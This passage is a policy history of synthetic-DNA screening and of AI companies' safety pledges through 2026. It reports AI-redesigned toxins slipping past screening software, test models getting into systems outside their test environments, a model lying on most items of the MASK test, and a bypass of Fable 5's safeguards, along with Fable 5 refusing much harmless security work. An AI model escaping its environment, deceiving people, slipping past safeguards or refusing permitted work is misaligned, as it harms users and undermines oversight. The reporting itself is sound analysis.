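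The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but nobody was required to test it again. If a member's screening later became lax, it might go unnoticed unless an outsider happened to place an order that exposed the lapse.

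### From guidance to a condition of funding

In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published screening guidance for suppliers of double-stranded DNA. It was voluntary, even for federally funded researchers. Some people in the industry were relieved to have a standard, while others complained that it was less strict than their existing practices. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organization, reported in 2015 that compliance was pervasive. It added that federally funded researchers were such a large share of American customers that the government could give suppliers a strong incentive to screen by telling those researchers where to buy.

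The government revised its guidance in October 2023. The new version covered RNA, single strands, shorter sequences and benchtop machines, and it asked companies to look for harmful sequences, including those from unregulated organisms. The same month, President Biden ordered officials to make screening a condition of research funding. The resulting 2024 framework would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they followed it. The government had not yet set up a way to check those declarations.

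The framework's first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed the order that also suspended much pathogen research, and it gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied. Companies that had spent money preparing for the framework could not be sure that their competitors would ever have to do the same.

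### What screening costs and whom it misses

Companies do not seem to publish what it costs them to screen an order. The software need not be expensive, since at least two non-profit projects give it away. The larger cost is having an expert examine flagged orders, most of which come from legitimate researchers. A supplier may earn only $70 to $90 from a gene of 1,000 base pairs, and an hour of a specialist's time could use up most of that. The price of DNA has fallen steadily but the cost of expert review has not, so screening takes up a growing share of the total cost, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

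Screening also gives honest customers nothing they would pay extra for. They may have to answer questions and wait longer for their orders, and they can avoid both by ordering from a company that doesn't screen. Companies that screen therefore face much the same problem as the oil importers who kept to their quotas in 1958, since their restraint lets competitors outside the scheme take business from them.

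The IGSC still represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But there are many small suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Market share is a poor measure of protection because a criminal needs only one supplier willing to fill the order.

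In 1939 United Aircraft gave up its sales to Japan about a week after the State Department named it as the exception. Publishing the names of DNA suppliers with weak checks would embarrass them, but it could make the problem worse by showing criminals where to buy. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want it to remain hard for a criminal to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The public would then have less information for judging whether the scheme works.

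### The test purchases of 2024

In May 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported testing 38 DNA suppliers. With the FBI's approval, they had ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Thirty-six suppliers filled the order. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the person placing the orders had used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and had misstated their employer. According to DC Journal, only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

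DC Journal also reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped the DNA, which means 24 of the 25 other companies did too. Membership therefore made almost no difference to the result. However, the test included only 13 members and used one kind of order that was designed to be difficult to screen, so it does not show that members would have missed an obvious request for a regulated virus.

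The IGSC responded that the study was misleading. It said the suppliers had known the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer. The first point has some merit, because a stranger with no link to a respected university might have faced more questions. But customer checks are meant to find out whether customers are who they claim to be, and the name given here was false.

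The second point may be true but not very reassuring. A supplier could follow the wording of its rules and still release something it should have questioned, as the *Chicago Tribune* did with its Midway story. If that happened, the members did not breach the scheme, and its terms were at fault.

Other evidence suggests that practice varies among companies. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies that screen and found that their methods differed in sensitivity and that they monitored the results differently. They blamed the lack of standard oversight. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to a shared office in 2025 "with zero questions". A short fragment cannot cause Ebola, and one purchase is weak evidence about the industry, but the check on the customer failed there too.

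### AI-designed proteins and the software fix

A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, next tested whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of known toxins that screening software would miss. The team ran the experiment entirely on computers. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says most of the redesigned toxins might have got past the software then in use.

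The researchers kept the finding confidential for ten months while they worked on a fix with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. They sent the patch to companies around the world and published in *Science* on October 2, 2025. In a second test, the patched software flagged 97 percent of the dangerous sequences. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* also reports that the patches improved the programs' detection of risky designs.

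This restraint had some advantages over earlier attempts to withhold research. The physicists of 1940 had to withhold their results until the war ended, and the biosecurity board of 2011 asked journals to leave out methods when there was no prospect of making those methods harmless. Horvitz's team needed secrecy only until suppliers had a defence, and the people who could provide it were already taking part.

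The experiment did not establish how many of the redesigned toxins would have worked, because nobody made them. Some suppliers may also not install the patch, and it cannot help companies that do not screen at all. A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four patched programs against a harder version of the problem. Two detected the sequences robustly, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still called for new screening methods because AI design tools will keep improving.

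### The rules of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a policy that requires anyone with federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, by the research training company CITI Program, explains that the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' own declarations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening systems, and HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

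The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, describes the policy's penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Benchtop DNA synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

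王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt welcomed the policy but regretted that it covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the new requirements do not cover machines already in laboratories, since manufacturers are encouraged but not required to take old ones back.

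Privately funded work is a substantial gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and those that sell only to privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost.

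Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). Civil penalties would be up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies and other organizations (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The House bill, introduced on August 31, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass a law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

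Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue and that adoption was expected in 2027. A similar proposal in New Zealand has stalled because it is part of a disputed bill on genetic modification.

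### Why suppliers ask for a law

Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, and Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have backed particular bills. Part of the reason is competition. According to the preamble of the November policy, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. A law would make every supplier pay for screening, so none could win customers by skipping it. Gulf Oil took a similar position in 1955, when it agreed to limit its imports only if other importers did.

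Suppliers also depend on one another's reputations. If someone used synthetic DNA in an attack, the public and Congress would probably blame the whole industry, including companies that had screened carefully for twenty years. Without a law, a company has no way to make a careless competitor improve its checks.

A law could also settle questions that companies would rather not decide themselves, such as which sequences are dangerous. They have repeatedly asked the government for an official list, and the Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to produce one. A supplier that followed an official standard could defend itself more easily if a customer misused its product. Under the voluntary scheme, it has to justify its own judgment to the customers it refuses and, if it makes a mistake, to the public.

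Large suppliers may also have a self-interested reason to support a screening law. They can spread the cost of experts and audits over many orders, while a small company might struggle to pay for them, so a badly written law could protect established suppliers from new competitors. Mehta and Hopkins take this danger seriously and want an open market in screening services that small suppliers could use. AEI argues that uniform standards would support innovation and prevent large companies from shaping the rules to their own advantage. The free screening software lowers the cost, but small suppliers would still have to pay for experts. Still, the leading companies were screening long before a law seemed likely, so keeping out competitors is unlikely to be their main reason for supporting one.

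Some biologists doubt that a law is worth the trouble. They regard screening as largely for show, since research institutions already have safety rules and turning DNA into a working pathogen takes skills that are hard to learn from a manual. Others fear that AI will make those skills less of an obstacle. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on June 3 and signed by researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

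An American law would also require foreign suppliers to screen if they wanted to keep selling to buyers in the United States, who account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China and India have large markets and no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, have joined the IGSC.

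## AI companies' safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

The pledges that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 were vaguer than DNA suppliers' screening, which requires a definite step for every order. The companies promised such things as testing their models for dangers and reporting what they found, but few of the pledges required them to withhold anything. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a clearer promise of restraint, but each company could decide when it applied.

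### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. National security was one of the stated reasons for the commitments. The companies promised to check whether their models could copy themselves or help someone break into computer systems or make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

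The strongest verb in the text is "commit", which is used for internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and for publishing reports on significant new models. Other verbs are weaker. Companies would "work toward" sharing information with governments and "invest in" protecting unreleased model weights, and a company could claim to have made that investment after spending very little. The reports "should include" safety test results, except for dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. Companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues, but do not promise to keep them that long.

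Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best without testing it or reporting on it. For the companies that signed in September, officials changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

The commitments included no penalties, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke a public promise. The risk of enforcement also gave company lawyers a reason to prefer "work toward" to "will".

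In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a second set of commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories included Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, and companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

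The companies explicitly promised voluntary restraint, but each sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. A company can also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining all this by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies. Ten came from the original sixteen Seoul signatories. The list had none from the other six, which were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati laboratory.

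Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's was the ability to give someone with a basic science degree significant help with a biological weapon. Nine policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. The policies differed in how firmly they bound the company. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models that reach its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

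### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough measure of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* It gives companies an average score of 53 percent, with scores ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own wording. Red-teaming, for instance, has three indicators: whether a company did its own testing, whether it brought in outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the listed dangers.

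Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. If two people using the same rubric disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a company could honestly believe it had kept a promise that an outsider thought it had broken.

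The weakest area was the security of model weights. The paper gives its average score as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. The figures differ only because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the table gives it full marks. The area ranks last on either figure. The next weakest, at 34 percent, was encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is a poor explanation for that score, since a company that pays people to find flaws has every reason to publicize it.

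Some of the high scores reflect little effort. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received the points without making any models that produced either. Without the labelling indicators, the overall average would be about 47 percent. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

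The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance was conduct the companies would have chosen anyway.

### Late reports and disputed thresholds

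The promise to publish safety reports is the easiest to check. On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without publishing a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this violated pledges the company had made in 2023 and 2024. According to the campaign group PauseAI, Google explained that it considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page report about three weeks later and a longer one in late June.

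That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* quotes TIME's finding that Google had given the institute this model only after releasing it. Neither set of commitments included a deadline for publishing a report, so Google could partly defend the delay. Its claim that the release was experimental was weaker, since anyone could use the model.

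OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models performed better on many tests. That was a fair reading of the 2023 commitments, which covered only the most powerful models. Meta did publish a report on Llama 4, but it had about as little detail as Google's first one. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, although xAI had agreed at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities.

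The companies were also slow to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February that most Seoul signatories had not met every part of their promise. xAI had published only a draft, and it later missed its own May 10 deadline for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

xAI's fuller framework, published in August, included an unusually precise limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. As Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts for The Midas Project, xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, since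 they often act on their own. A numerical limit at least let outsiders see the problem, which vaguer promises would have hidden.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside analysts Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

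Google had promised new safety evaluations when an update materially improved a model's performance. The same month, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seems plausible but is not established.

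OpenAI and Google had no independent body that could tell them before a release what their own rules required, whereas American editors in 1942 could telephone the Office of Censorship when the press code was unclear.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than most. If safety measures fell behind, it implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy also had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

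The policy changed what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against the theft of its models and their use in making chemical and biological weapons, including filters on users' requests and the models' answers. It had also disclosed that in the policy's first year it completed one set of evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests. Anthropic (2026) judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The revised policy of October 2024 doubled the permitted interval between evaluations to six months.

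On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the main reason: if one company stopped while its competitors went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

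Anthropic (2026) also cites the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived before the studies finished. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

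Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised new public reports on the risks of its models. It will still delay development if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay until it matches its leading competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them can make such a case. Gulf Oil had set a similar condition for limiting its imports, but it could eventually check its competitors' import figures, while Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

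Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Gallagher is much more critical, but agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it bound only one company. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless competitors did not, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. It later kept its Mythos models from general release, which shows that it could still hold a model back without such a promise.

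### The White House Accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got into computer systems outside their test environments. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed safety pledges in 2023, were not among the signatories.

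Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
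- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to delay or withhold a model, so the Accord is less restrictive than the Seoul commitments. It improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for outside checks, but the results go to the board of the company under review.

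The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Newsweek's commentary objected that morality was an odd thing to rely on in corporate boardrooms (summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

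The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last promise is only that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

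Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear how strict the minimum standards will be, who will count as independent, and whether the public will see what the auditors find. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by setting up a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan, without yet changing how it handles a dangerous model.

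The government may ask the companies for more. In October 2026 its AI task force began a 120-day effort to decide how to handle AI, and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The effort ends in mid-February 2027, shortly after the companies' last deadline.

### A step towards law or a substitute for it

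In September 2023 the White House called its commitments an "important bridge to government action". Supporters of self-policing can point to progress toward such action. After Anthropic adopted a safety framework, eleven other companies did the same. California and New York then passed laws requiring frontier AI labs to publish such frameworks and follow them, and a European Union code of practice imposed similar obligations on its signatories. Legislators had working examples to build on, and companies had learned which safeguards were practical.

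Gallagher argues that these laws left too much of the old system in place, because companies still write most of the rules and check their own compliance. Before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with it and kept its fuller policy voluntary. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks.

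Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks California was right not to prescribe detailed standards because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose them well. Gallagher partly agrees but wants someone other than the companies to write the rules. In American financial auditing, an expert non-profit board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. That seems a better model than detailed legislation or the present arrangement, but nobody has set up an equivalent for AI.

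The evidence that voluntary pledges lead to regulation is stronger in California, New York and Europe, where voluntary practices have become legal duties, than at the US federal level. The companies that made commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later federal officials responded to a series of security failures with another voluntary agreement.

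Some company leaders now want binding limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. The legislation might also require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that the measure OpenAI suggested, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

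Neither proposal had taken effect by early December 2026, so they are not yet evidence of restraint. Both are meant to bind competitors as well as the company proposing them, which would address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour.

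## Anthropic's withheld Mythos models and the government orders of 2026

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced on April 7, 2026, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By the end of June, the US government had opposed the company's plan to share the model more widely, ordered it to keep two later models from foreigners, and then withdrawn that order.

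### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could use it to repair software before attackers had a model as good. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

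Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed. It published cryptographic hashes for many of the others, digital fingerprints it can later use to prove what it knew without revealing the details now. Physicists who withheld papers in 1940 had a similar assurance of eventual credit.

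This restraint cost Anthropic less than keeping the model entirely to itself would have. Partners were to pay for the model once their free use ran out, and the model's reputation was good publicity. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* mentions accusations that the company was overhyping its product. But Anthropic was competing closely with OpenAI, and it gave up sales to everyone outside the programme.

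Later in April, Anthropic proposed adding some 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed this on security grounds, according to The Star's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Officials had some reason to worry, because Anthropic was investigating a report that week that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission.

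Officials also worried about computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* explains that Trump's adviser David Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less of it than its competitors, so new users might limit the government's access. The NSA was one of the roughly 50 organizations already using the model. This concern was closer to a large customer's objection to sharing, although the government also had national security work to do, and it had little to do with keeping a dangerous tool from attackers.

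On June 2 Anthropic announced a much larger expansion, to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries. It mentioned several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, but what changed officials' minds is unclear. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that checking and patching them was now the slowest part of the work. The company expected many other AI developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time.

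### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the White House was trying to decide how to examine such models. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials then drafted an executive order that would have given them and selected partners access to new models in the 90 days before release, if the developer agreed.

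Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had called Trump that morning and reportedly raised an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

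Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without an orderly process, officials would react to the next alarm with whatever they could put together quickly.

The order that Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the window for government access to 30 days. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. The public may have to wait longer, since the window precedes only this limited release.

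Section 3(c), unchanged from the leaked May draft, provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise never to block a model, because section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure or damage to their reputations as their competitors joined.

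### From the release of Fable 5 to the shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It got around the problem crudely, by having Fable 5 refuse much harmless security work along with the dangerous kind.

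US officials helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the officials had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A similar source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that they had not objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, so the warning may have been prompted.

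The two sides give different accounts of Friday, June 12. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks says they asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei he was making a bad decision. An Anthropic source says officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" they would not describe. In both accounts, officials first asked for voluntary restraint, then used compulsion the same day when they did not get it.

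At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

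The order was binding, so Anthropic's compliance was no longer voluntary restraint. The order's legal basis was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for it: a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

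### How dangerous the bypass was

Lutnick said he feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that officials suspected a China-linked group had already got into Mythos. That suspicion would explain an order against foreigners better than Amazon's report does, since an American criminal could use the same bypass. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, it is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in the talks.

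Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no frontier AI lab could release new models.

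Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026), disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but some outsiders took its side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

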